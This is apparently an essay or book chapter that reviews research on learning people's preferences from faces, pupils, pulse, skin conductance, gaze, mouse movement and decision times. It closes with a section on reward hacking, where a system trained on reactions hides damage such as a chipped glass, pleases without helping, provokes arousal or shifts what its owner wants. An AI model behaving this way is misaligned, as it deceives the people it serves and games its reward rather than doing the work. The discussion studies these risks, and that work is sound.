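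Cui and colleagues warn that such a network may work worse for people unlike those in its training data, and the observers in the taxi game had an average age of 20. Cultural differences could be large. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to express fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. These studies tested how people interpret faces, not which faces they make, but a network trained on human annotators' labels could inherit the annotators' interpretations.

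### Acting for the camera

People who know that a robot learns from their faces can act out their reactions. This may make the robot's task easier, as it did in the museum, because acted expressions tend to be clearer than real ones. In *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions*, people judged that posed faces showed surprise and sadness more than genuine faces did. A robot that gives more weight to clear expressions would therefore give more weight to people who act. In a shared kitchen, someone who exaggerates a grimace at every misplaced cup could end up deciding where everything goes, even if a quieter person cares more.

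Cui and colleagues worry that people could manipulate a robot at others' expense. For example, if a hospital robot is trying to stay out of the way in busy corridors, someone in a hurry could scowl whenever it didn't let them pass, until it learned to block other people instead.

Timing might help distinguish deliberate facial expressions from genuine ones. *Distinct temporal features of genuine and deliberate facial expressions of surprise* found that the two unfold differently over time. But the researchers did not ask people in the genuine group how surprised they had felt, so some may not have been very surprised. A robot that discounted every deliberate expression would also ignore an owner who frowned on purpose to make it stop.

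## What pupils, heart rate and skin conductance can show

Most people can fake a smile or a scowl more easily than they can make their palms sweat. Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, cite how easily people fake outward behaviour as one reason to measure bodily responses instead. The pupils, sweat glands and heart all respond to arousal, the intensity of bodily activation, but they also respond to light, heat and physical exertion.

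### What the sensors record

An eye-tracking camera measures the width of the pupil, which ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres. *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) describes how the pupil narrows in bright light or when the eye focuses on something close, and widens with arousal or mental effort. When a light comes on, the pupil starts to narrow after about 0.2 seconds and reaches its smallest size by about 1.5 seconds, but it can take many seconds to recover after the light goes off. Even attending to something bright without looking at it narrows the pupil slightly.

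Skin conductance measures how easily a small electric current passes between two electrodes on the skin. It rises when the sweat glands become active, even if no sweat is visible. *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* distinguishes a slow level, which drifts over minutes or hours, from quick peaks that come 1 to 5 seconds after an event. Heat also raises skin conductance, often before the person notices feeling too warm, according to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*. Sensors on the fingers usually give a better signal than sensors on the wrist, but they get in the way more. *Hypnotic Modulation of Autonomic Nervous System (ANS) Activity* adds that humidity affects the readings and that they can differ between the left and right wrists.

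An optical sensor on the finger or wrist detects the surge of blood with each heartbeat. Software can use this signal to calculate the heart rate, the variation in time between beats (heart rate variability) and the size of each surge (pulse amplitude). Some of these measures are slow. Saffaryazdi and colleagues needed at least 20 seconds of data to calculate heart rate variability, and a household robot might put away several glasses in that time.

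*Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* (Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people wore three devices at once, including an ordinary smartwatch, while they did memory tasks, heard an unexpected honk and jogged on the spot. All the devices detected large changes between activities, but they were less sensitive to small differences in mental effort, and movement affected some more than others. The joggers rested their hands on the back of a chair to keep their arms still, so activities that move the arms, such as washing up, would be a harder test.

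### Intensity without direction

In 1960 Hess and Polt reported that pupils widen at pleasant pictures and narrow at unpleasant ones. If they had been right, a camera could have told a welcome surprise from an unwelcome one. According to *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of consumer research, later researchers took wide pupils as a sign that people liked a product, and found that pupil responses to advertisements correlated with sales. But the pupils may have widened because the advertisements were interesting or arousing, whether or not people liked the products.

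In *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* (2008), Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues point out that the early research used as few as five people and five pictures, with no statistical analysis. They showed 27 students 96 black-and-white photographs, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant sets. The three sets were equally bright, and people had previously rated the pleasant and unpleasant sets as equally arousing.

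The students' pupils first narrowed in response to the light from each picture. From about two seconds after a picture appeared, they were wider for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. Skin conductance was also higher for pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The most arousing pleasant pictures and the most arousing unpleasant ones had equivalent effects on both measures.

Heart rate did differ, slowing by 1.8 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures, 0.9 for pleasant ones and 0.8 for neutral ones. A difference of one beat per minute would be hard for a watch to detect while its wearer is walking about. The heart also may not slow in response to real events, since a real threat usually makes it speed up.

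If pleasant and unpleasant surprises are equally likely to produce a certain trace, a robot learns nothing from the trace about whether the event was welcome. A robot that treated arousal as bad would learn not to drop glasses, but also not to bring in a birthday cake with lit candles.

Arousal could still be useful if something else supplied the sign. Suppose a reaction has size m, and another source, such as a camera, correctly guesses whether it is positive or negative with probability q. If positive and negative reactions are equally common and equally easy to recognise, the best estimate of the signed reaction after a positive guess is

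q · m − (1 − q) · m = (2q − 1) · m

With q = 0.6, a reaction of size 10 counts for only 2. *Looking at pictures* (1993) gives some support for combining sources in this way, because people's facial muscle activity varied with how pleasant they found a picture, while their skin conductance varied with how arousing they found it. But faces often show little, and arousal depends on surprise as well as on what is at stake, so a loud bang can produce a large reaction in someone with nothing at stake.

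### Surprise and uncertainty in the pupil

The pupil also responds to what people expect. Lavín, San Martín and Rosales Jubal (2014), in *Pupil dilation signals uncertainty and surprise in a learning gambling task*, had ten people draw 200 cards from four decks. Every card won money, but some then lost money. Half the cards in two of the decks carried a loss, as did one in ten in the other two. The players had to discover this for themselves.

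Pupils widened more after rare losses than after common ones, which fits a response to surprise. But the rare losses were also five times as large ($1,250 versus $250 in the decks that paid $100 a card, for example). The analysis grouped losses only by likelihood, so the wider pupils could partly reflect how much the players had lost.

Before any loss appeared, the players spent three seconds looking at their winnings. Their pupils widened more during this time when a loss was unlikely than when the chances were even. The difference did not appear until the second 50 draws, presumably because the players had begun to learn the odds. Lavín and colleagues conclude that the pupil widens more when people are *less* uncertain about a coming loss.

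*Task-evoked pupil responses reflect internal belief states* (Colizoli, de Gee and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite relationship between pupil size and uncertainty. Fifteen people judged whether a noisy cloud of dots was drifting up or down, and earned more money the more often they were right. While they waited to learn whether they were right, their pupils were wider on trials where a model of the task implied that they were less confident. After they found out, their pupils were wider if they had been wrong. This pattern resembled the predictions of a model in which the pupil widens as the reward falls further short of what the person expected.

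People's confidence can vary even when the task stays the same. *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome* (de Gee, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 32 students judged which way a faint striped pattern was tilted and reported whether they were sure. They were right about 71 per cent of the time. Their pupils widened more after the word "error" than after "correct", and the difference was larger when they had been sure.

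When the students looked at the same two words without doing the task, "correct" widened their pupils more. The response during the task therefore seems to have depended on what they learned from the word about their own judgement, rather than on how it looked. Confidence no longer had a reliable effect when the researchers hid the words among random letters and the students reported not seeing them. Similarly, someone who only partly sees where a robot puts a glass may show no surprise at an odd choice of shelf.

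The most surprising outcome in this experiment, an error that a student was sure they had not made, was also the most disappointing, so a reaction to it could reflect either surprise or disappointment. The calibration recordings for brain-signal decoders have the same problem.

### Could timing reveal the sign?

Van Slooten, Jahfari and colleagues (2018), in *How pupil responses track value-based decision-making during and after reinforcement learning*, found a possible way to separate good news from bad. They analysed data from 34 people who learned which symbol paid out more often in each of three pairs of coloured symbols. In the easiest pair, one symbol paid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and in the hardest the figures were 60 and 40. A sound after each choice indicated whether it had paid. The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices to estimate the signed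 prediction error on every trial.

The pupil widened about one second after the sound and narrowed about a second later. It widened more when the person thought the two symbols were close in value, and so was less certain of having picked the better one. It did not widen more when the outcome was surprising. Between 1.8 and 3.0 seconds after the sound, it narrowed more when the outcome was worse than expected than when it was better. If this held everywhere, a robot could ignore the early widening and use the later narrowing to judge whether an outcome was better or worse than the person expected.

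Van Slooten and colleagues offer another explanation. As people learned to choose well, unpleasant surprises became rarer than pleasant ones, so the unpleasant ones may have stood out more. Events that stand out more can make the pupil both widen and narrow more. In that case, the narrowing would reflect how much an outcome stood out, and a rare pleasant surprise might produce it too.

In the dot experiment, bad news went with a *wider* pupil, measured 3 to 6 seconds after the answer, which also makes a general rule look doubtful. Both results could be correct, since the tasks and the timing differ, but a decoder trained on the symbols to treat a narrower pupil as a sign of bad news might interpret reactions to the dots backwards.

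Pupil size is also harder to interpret in ordinary rooms than in a laboratory. Van Slooten and colleagues had people rest their heads on a support and stare at a dot on a screen, with the colours matched for brightness and about three seconds between trials. In a kitchen, someone's pupils will narrow within a second or two if they glance from the robot to a sunlit window, or from the far side of the room to a glass in their hand, whatever they think of the robot. A robot could measure the light and try to subtract its effect, but *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* reports that the effect of arousal on the pupil also depends on how bright the surroundings are.

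The symbol experiment also used 360 choices per person and did not test whether a single response could be classified as a reaction to good or bad news. Timing might help in a game on a screen, where the software controls the brightness and records when each event occurs. It seems unlikely to work for a robot whose owner can look around freely.

### A car trained on drivers' pulses

Arousal can serve as a reward signal if nearly everything that causes it is bad. This is roughly true of driving through a maze, the task used in *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), an early attempt to train a machine on bodily reactions. Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car between walls and over ramps, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the hands and feet to the muscles and vital organs, so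 the pulse in the finger shrinks. In one recording, the pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall.

McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the driver's pulse amplitude from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values meant more stress. On parts of the drive that it had not trained on, the typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. This was much better than random guessing, but always predicting the driver's average would also beat random guessing. The network did give low values to scenes that could plausibly be stressful, such as a wall close ahead or a turn in a tight space.

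A program then learned to drive the car by trial and error, with the reward

r̂ = λ · r + (1 − λ) · r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody wore a sensor at this stage, because the network predicted pulse amplitude from the car's view. The main results used the network trained on one driver, but the researchers report similar results with networks trained on the other drivers.

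The car had to keep its speed up in one task, get far from its starting point in another, and reach a goal in the third. A crash lost the car 10 points and ended the attempt. Averaged over ten training runs, the car learned faster in all three tasks with a suitable mixture of the two rewards than with either alone. A λ of about 0.25, which puts three-quarters of the weight on the predicted pulse, worked best.

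The car stayed safe by hardly moving when the pulse had too much weight. The formula has the same flaw as the brain-signal reward of 1 − p, because the car earns points at every step just for staying somewhere quiet.

One remedy was to phase out the pulse signal. McDuff and Kapoor set its share of the reward to 1/N on the Nth attempt, so it fell from 100 per cent on the first attempt to about 1 per cent by the 95th. The car learned early not to crash, and then drove longer without crashing than it did with the best fixed share.

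The network might only have learned to estimate the distance to the nearest wall. To check, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its prediction with 1 − e^(−d), where d is the true distance, and the car learned the speed task less well. But this is a weak test, because the formula reaches 95 per cent of its maximum at a distance of 3 and so hardly distinguishes a fairly safe position from a very safe one. A distance reward with a better scale might have worked as well as the network's prediction.

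The method suits danger because people's bodies react before the harm occurs. A program that learned only from crashes would need many of them, but one that uses a person's pulse can also learn from near misses. Drivers largely agree that hitting walls is bad, so one person's reactions can stand in for another's. McDuff and Kapoor could therefore decide in advance that a shrinking pulse should lower the reward. They set the car's goal through the task reward and used the pulse only to make the car drive more carefully.

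Few other values work like this. A passenger's pulse may shrink on a fast bend because they are terrified or because they are thrilled. Many things that people care about hardly affect the pulse. Someone may feel strongly that a robot shouldn't waste food, yet stay calm as it throws away half a loaf.

### Conversation and music

Saffaryazdi and colleagues tried to infer valence as well as arousal. Twenty-three people discussed emotional photographs with an animated character on a screen. One version of the character was neutral. For the other version, software estimated each person's arousal and valence every five seconds from EEG, pulse and skin conductance. The character then mirrored the estimated emotion and replied sympathetically. The table shows how often the software's estimates of high or low arousal and positive or negative valence matched what people reported.

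| Signal | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Pulse | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| Skin conductance | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| All three | 69.1% | 57.3% |

Combining the signals improved the estimate of arousal by about four percentage points over the pulse alone, but the pulse alone was slightly better for estimating valence. If a robot used the combined valence estimate, with q = 0.573, to determine the sign of a reaction, a reaction of size 10 would count for about 1.5.

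People had larger skin conductance peaks and greater heart rate variability with the empathetic version, while their EEG did not reliably differ. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that the conversation was more joyful and engaging. But some participants said afterwards that the empathetic version had made them nervous, which would also raise skin conductance, and one called it "weird". Participants rated the empathetic version as more likeable, which suggests that much of the extra arousal was pleasant, but the researchers needed a questionnaire to find that out. They also didn't test a version that expressed emotion without using sensors, so the sympathetic replies might have worked just as well without them.

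Bodily signals may be more informative about whether people trust a system. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people used three music recommenders. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the person would like it. The researchers could set the three recommenders to be right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time because the same people had rated the songs about three months earlier. Participants rated every excerpt and, after every ten, how much they trusted the recommender.

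Those trust ratings followed accuracy from the first ten songs onwards. In the EEG recordings, theta activity over the front of the head was weaker with the 80 per cent recommender than with the other two. It did not reliably distinguish the 50 per cent recommender from the 20 per cent one, although people trusted the 20 per cent one less. Alpha activity, a slightly faster rhythm, was weaker during songs that people rated highly and songs that were better than they had expected.

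Pupil width added less. It had no reliable link to the signed prediction error, but it did respond to some failed predictions. When the 80 per cent recommender predicted a dislike, people's pupils were wider if they liked the song. When the 20 per cent recommender predicted a dislike, their pupils were wider if they *disliked* it (though a caption in the paper gives the opposite directions). Cheung and colleagues explain that people had learned to expect the opposite of what the 20 per cent recommender predicted, so disliking the song surprised them. If so, the pupil widened for a pleasant surprise in the first case and an unpleasant one in the second.

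The predictions also influenced the ratings. People rated songs they had previously liked 0.78 points lower on a nine-point scale after being told they would dislike them. A recommender that learned from those ratings would partly be learning from its own predictions.

Cheung and colleagues looked for average differences across all trials and did not try to work out from one person's signals whether that person trusted a recommender. Their results therefore don't show that EEG or an eye tracker could replace a question that people answered only once every ten songs.

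## Gaze, mouse movement and decision time as evidence of preference

A computer can record where people point the mouse and how long they take to click, and a webcam can estimate where they look, so companies could collect these signals from millions of users without attaching sensors to anyone. The signals are only partly involuntary, because people read a page and move a mouse on purpose, though seldom to tell the system what they think of the page.

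### Watching people read chatbots' answers

For a dataset released in June 2026, Chang and colleagues had 59 online workers question chatbots about topics the workers had probably heard of but did not know well. In each of 1,336 tasks, a worker asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. In the rest, the worker saw one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and the text character the worker seemed to be looking at.

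The researchers summarised these recordings as features, such as how long the mouse or gaze stayed on each answer, how far through the text it got, and its average position in each of 20 time intervals. They also included the lengths of the question and answers. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, used these features to predict which of two answers the worker preferred.

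They also tested whether the predictions could improve language models. They trained eight small models to imitate the chatbots' answers, and then to favour the answers that the forest predicted workers would prefer. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the second stage of training.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Gain in average score |
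|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | n/a | 0.11 |

The text did not predict the workers' preferences well because the answers had few obvious errors and the workers were not experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with them only 53 per cent of the time. The rise in accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent may be slightly overstated because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including the questions they later used for testing. Without that selection, accuracy was 61 per cent.

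Mouse data helped most with long answers, which did not fit in their boxes. Workers had to move the mouse onto an answer to scroll through it, so its position followed their gaze closely. With short answers they could leave the mouse anywhere, and the forest relied more on gaze. Mouse position therefore seems to have been useful mainly as a record of what workers were reading. It might be much less useful on a website that displayed whole answers without scrolling.

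Reading is also an imperfect sign of preference. Workers tended to finish the answers they preferred and spend longer on them, but people also reread sentences that confuse them. Attention also varied with an answer's position on the screen. Workers focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the lines below in the left-hand answer, which they read faster. A system that treated attention as a sign of quality would therefore rate the same sentence differently depending on which side of the screen it appeared on.

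The training results are harder to explain. The models improved more when trained on the forest's predicted preferences than on the real ones it had learned to predict. One reason may be that the training method gave confident predictions more weight, while the workers' own votes had no confidence figures. But models trained on predictions from text had the same advantage and improved little. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but the trained models worse, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the webcam data. In a small check on one model, human judges also preferred its answers after training with mouse and gaze data, but they did not judge the mouse-only version, which had scored best.

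Unlike an ordinary reward model, the method cannot score new answers during training, because somebody must read each answer first. Also, when workers saw one answer at a time, the features explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in their scores. The features helped to show which of two answers a worker preferred but gave very little indication of whether either was good.

### When most people do nothing

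Chang and colleagues could train their forest because every worker had stated a preference. A company usually has only logs in which some users copy an answer and most do nothing. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify two problems with learning from such logs. First, a satisfied reader may close the window without reacting, so silence does not mean dislike. Second, the answers that get a reaction are not a random sample of the good ones. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in a casual chat, so counting every uncopied answer as a failure would make it look as if people dislike chatting.

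Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if they were inclined to act on it, and Y is 1 if they copied it. Anyone who copied an answer therefore liked it. Someone who did not copy it may have liked it but not been inclined to copy, disliked it although they were inclined to copy good answers, or neither liked it nor been inclined to copy. The correction works as follows:

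1. One small neural network estimates y, the chance that the user liked the answer, and another estimates t, the chance that they were inclined to copy. Both use only the text of the prompt and answer.
2. If the user copied the answer, the method sets the probability that they liked it to 1. If not, it uses Bayes' rule, which gives y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).
3. The first network trains on these probabilities as if they were labels, so an uncopied answer can count as partly liked and partly disliked. The second network trains on the matching probabilities that the user was inclined to copy.
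4. The method recalculates the probabilities with the updated networks and repeats.

Not copying an answer is stronger evidence of dislike when people usually copy the answers they like. Suppose the prior probability y that a user likes an answer is 0.6, and users never copy answers they dislike. If the user doesn't copy an answer in a casual chat, where the probability t of copying a liked answer might be 0.3, there is still a 51 per cent chance that they liked it. For a factual question with t at 0.95, the chance falls to 7 per cent.

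Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased, meaning that its average loss is the same as if it used the users' true preferences. But they assume that the probabilities in the second step are already correct, and the logs may not be enough to make them so. If 18 per cent of users copy a certain kind of answer, it could be that 60 per cent like it and 30 per cent of those copy it, or that 30 per cent like it and 60 per cent of those copy it. Swapping y and t changes no prediction about copying, and the training rules for the two networks are the same except that y and t are swapped. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the same behaviour fits different combinations of wants and habits. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer would settle it, because if 60 per cent said yes, t would have to be 0.3.

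The experiments used simulated reactions, not records of real people copying answers. The researchers took three datasets of rated answers, divided the answers into liked and disliked, and simulated which of the liked ones would get a reaction. On the safety dataset, ImplicitRM explained 79 per cent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 75 per cent for the best rival method and 55 per cent for a model that treated a lack of reaction as dislike. On the other two datasets, ImplicitRM explained 31 and 52 per cent, compared with 12 and 15 per cent for the model that treated a lack of reaction as dislike.

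Those are large improvements, but they mostly concern the first fault. The simulation gave every liked answer the same chance of a reaction, whatever its subject, so it left out good chats that nobody copies. It also assumed that people copy only what they like, but a real user might copy an answer to show a colleague how bad it is.

### Decision time and the strength of a preference

When people do choose, the time they take can show how strong their preference is, which the choice alone does not. Someone who picks the low cupboard over the high shelf probably cares more about the difference if they answer instantly than if they hesitate. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that people make this kind of inference about one another.

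The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards one option at an average rate v, the strength of the preference, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold, a for one option or −a for the other. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas. With one unit of noise,

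P(preferred option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The table gives some examples.

| Preference strength | Threshold | Chooses preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Decision time is most useful when preferences are strong. If the threshold is 1, raising the strength from 2 to 3 raises the consistency of choices only from 98 to 99.8 per cent, a difference that would take hundreds of choices to detect. But the average decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. When an online shop's customers skip nearly every product, for example, the skips alone do not show which products they nearly bought.

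The 2024 study combines choices and decision times by counting each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average decision time, which equals v/a. In simulations based on three sets of human data, a program that used this ratio found people's favourite option more reliably than one that used choices alone. But the simulated people chose exactly according to the drift-diffusion model, so the result shows how much decision time helps if the model is right.

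### Learning preferences from noisy choices

Economists have used decision time to study whether choosing something more often means preferring it. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that it need not. In its example, a person chooses between 1 dollar for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 dollars, and their appetite for risk varies from moment to moment. They take the certain dollar 60 per cent of the time, but on those occasions they prefer it only mildly. They sometimes prefer the gamble strongly, so on average it is worth slightly more to them. Without assumptions about how preferences fluctuate, choice frequencies give no information about which option has the higher average value.

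Decision times can fill this gap if people decide faster when the difference in value feels larger at that moment. Say a person chooses x with probability p and y otherwise, and let F(x, t) and F(y, t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average value as y if

p · F(x, t) ≥ (1 − p) · F(y, t) for every t

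In other words, whatever deadline an observer picks, the person must have chosen x before it at least as often as y. Since quick choices reflect large differences, large differences then favour x at least as often as y, and the average cannot favour y. With the certain dollar and the gamble, the quickest choices all go to the gamble, but most choices go to the dollar. Neither option passes the test, so an observer using it would draw no conclusion rather than the wrong one.

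If the fluctuations are symmetric, decision times can rank options that the person has never compared. Someone who chooses tea slowly over coffee but quickly over juice probably prefers coffee to juice, because the slower choice suggests that coffee is closer to tea in the person's preferences. Speed should be measured by the (1 − p)/p percentile of the decision times for tea, rather than the mean or median, where p is the proportion of choices in which the person picks tea. If the person picks tea 80 per cent of the time, that is the 25th percentile.

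The theorem replaces an assumption about fluctuations with one about how decision speed relates to strength of preference. It also assumes that people choose whatever seems better to them at the moment. The test would therefore fail to detect Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse twin, who always picks what they want least, and would infer the reverse of each of the twin's preferences. Few people would worry about that case, but the assumed link between speed and strength is more doubtful.

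### Slow for some other reason

The last row of the drift-diffusion table describes a cautious person, who needs twice as much evidence before choosing. They have a stronger preference than the person in the row above but take twice as long to decide. Both have a v/a ratio of 0.5, so an observer who relied on the ratio would think they cared equally. The cautious person chooses more consistently, which could reveal the difference, but only if the observer sees them face the same choice many times.

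Caution causes less error when a system ranks one person's options, since dividing every value by the same threshold leaves the order unchanged. It matters more when a system compares people, or when one person is more careful about some choices than others. For example, someone might think for a long time about where to put a wedding present *because* they care about it.

Distraction has a similar effect. If a buzzing phone adds 0.44 time units to each choice of the person with strength 2, their average time rises to 0.92, the same as for someone whose preference is a quarter as strong. The 2024 study acknowledges that online workers' wandering attention could make their times unreliable, and suggests using eye tracking to filter them. An enforced wait can hide the decision time completely. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, people with stronger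 preferences answered faster, whether they could take their time or had to hurry. When they had to wait ten seconds before answering, this link nearly disappeared, probably because many had already decided before they were allowed to answer.

Researchers have also mistakenly treated quick choices as evidence of intuition. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, reanalysed two sets of choices and found that neither type of choice was systematically faster once they allowed for strength of preference. A fast answer might come from a strong preference, an instinct or an eagerness to finish, and we can't tell which from response time alone.

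Several groups nevertheless want to use decision times to train reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses them, with a training objective designed so that small errors in the model of decision times do not bias the learned rewards.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use decision time to estimate the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of raters mildly prefer answer A, with strength 0.5, and 30 per cent strongly prefer B, with strength 2. With a threshold of 1, A gets about 52 per cent of the votes, although the average preference favours B by 0.25. A designer who wanted to follow the average preference would therefore be misled by votes alone. Echenique and colleagues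 estimate that average by weighting each vote according to its speed, which works even if each rater votes once and stays anonymous. On simulated data and on real choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, their method did about as well as one that was given the threshold in advance, while methods based on votes alone stayed biased however much data was used.

The main result requires all raters to share a threshold, although the researchers discuss adjustments for when they do not. If some raters are impatient, the method will treat their quick choices as signs of strong preference and give their views extra weight. Response times are also harder to interpret when people rate chatbots, because raters have to read the answers before choosing, and a long answer takes longer to read whether or not they like it. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training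 language models do not yet record response times. Anyone who starts recording them should probably record reading time separately.

### Does looking reveal a preference or help create it?

People usually look last at the option they go on to choose. This may be because they look at what they like, or because looking at something makes them like it. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment by Shimojo and colleagues that tried to separate these explanations. When people had to shift their gaze to one face more often than another, their preference for it rose by about 10 per cent. Seeing one face for longer without moving their eyes had no such effect. But *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* cites later work that found similar gaze patterns when people made judgements unrelated to preference, so part of the pattern may come from deciding rather than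 liking.

Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel built an influence of gaze into the drift-diffusion model in 2010. As Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, present it, the evidence x for the option a person is looking at changes at each moment by

Δx = d · (A_looked − θ · A_other) + noise

The two values of A represent how good the options are, d sets the speed, and θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the option the person is not looking at. If both options are worth 6 and θ is 0.5, the evidence moves by 3d towards whichever one they are looking at, so they will tend to choose the one they look at longer. If the options are worth 8 and 2, the evidence moves towards the better one wherever they look. Gaze can therefore settle a close decision but rarely overturns a clear preference. If both options are worth −6, the equation implies that looking at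 one pushes the person towards the other. To interpret someone's gaze, a system would therefore need information about whether they were choosing between treats or between chores.

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested whether gaze could be used to change moral decisions. People heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two responses on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer secretly picked one as the target. Once a person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other response for at least 250, the computer prompted them to choose. People picked the target 58 per cent of the time in one experiment with 20 people, and 55 per cent in another with 21 people who could also answer before the prompt. In interviews after the first experiment,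 nobody had noticed that the prompt's timing depended on their gaze.

Even taken at face value, this result does not show that looking creates a preference. The computer controlled when people had to answer, not where they looked. If people look at whichever response they are considering, interrupting them while they consider the target will make them more likely to choose it, even if their gaze does not influence their thinking.

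Pärnamets and colleagues also excluded trials in a way that could have inflated their main result. If a person did not look at both responses for long enough within three seconds, the computer asked for a choice anyway, and the main analysis left that trial out. But people who already favour the other response may barely glance at the target, which would make their trials more likely to be excluded. Suppose gaze and timing have no effect, and people favour each response in 50 of 100 trials. If 20 of the trials in which they favour the other response run out of time, people choose the target in 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5 per cent.

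Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley raised this objection in 2018 after repeating the experiment. They found that the effect on moral choices disappeared when they included the trials that had run out of time. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their own effect survived that check. Falandays and Spivey suspected that the results differed because Newell and Le Pelley had reused the original questions with people from another culture, who might have had firmer opinions about them. They therefore chose 36 moral statements that divided opinion almost evenly in a pilot survey and tested them on 56 students.

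Students chose the target in 62.7 per cent of the trials that did not run out of time, but in only 20.2 per cent of those that did, as the objection predicts. Over all the trials the figure was 52.3 per cent, which differed reliably from chance in a simple test but not in one that allowed for differences between people and statements. Falandays and Spivey read this as support for the original finding, but selection seems to have produced most of the apparent effect. A small real effect may remain among people who are nearly undecided.

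For a system that learns from gaze, even a small effect of gaze on choice would matter, especially in close decisions, where the evidence about preferences is weakest. If a page layout draws the eye to one of two equally good answers, that answer could get both more attention and slightly more votes, and the two signals would seem to confirm each other. Randomly swapping the answers' positions would keep the layout from favoring the same one every time.

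Bad timing can also make people choose against their own values. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* describes a hypothetical woman who has given up veal on moral grounds, though it is still her favourite dish. Her eyes move back and forth between the veal and the chicken on a menu, and she orders the veal because the waiter arrives while she is looking at it. A second or two later she might have ordered the chicken. An app that tracked her eyes and recorded her order would have two pieces of evidence that she wanted veal, and would probably recommend it next time.

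## What happens when a system is trained to change people's reactions

An app that keeps recommending veal to a woman who has given it up has inferred her preferences incorrectly. A worse problem could arise if the app were rewarded each time she ordered, because it might learn to flash its order button whenever her eyes landed on the veal. It could then produce orders without correctly inferring what she wants.

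Better sensors, more data or simply asking the person can correct a misread reaction. They do not help when a system acts to produce a reaction, because the reaction may be genuine and the system may read it correctly. Suppose a kitchen robot chips a glass and puts it away with the chip facing the wall. The owner sees a tidy shelf and smiles. Because the smile is genuine, a more accurate smile detector would only reward the robot more reliably for hiding the damage.

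### Routes to a better reaction

A robot that gains points for smiles and loses them for flinches can raise its score by doing its job better. It can also raise it in ways that do the owner no good:

- It can please people without helping them, like the chatbot that earned hearts with warm goodbyes.
- It can hide its errors, for example by pushing a broken glass to the back of the cupboard.
- It can lower expectations, so that its errors no longer startle anyone.
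- It can provoke arousal. If the reward rises with the owner's pulse, carrying the glasses in a tall stack will pay.
- It can change what the owner wants. Someone who has drunk from plastic cups for a year may stop caring about the glasses, and plastic cups are much harder to break.

The robot can learn to do this without planning it. Trial and error strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a good reaction, and the reward is the same whether the robot did good work or hid a chip.

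### Why reliable failure can score better than rare failure

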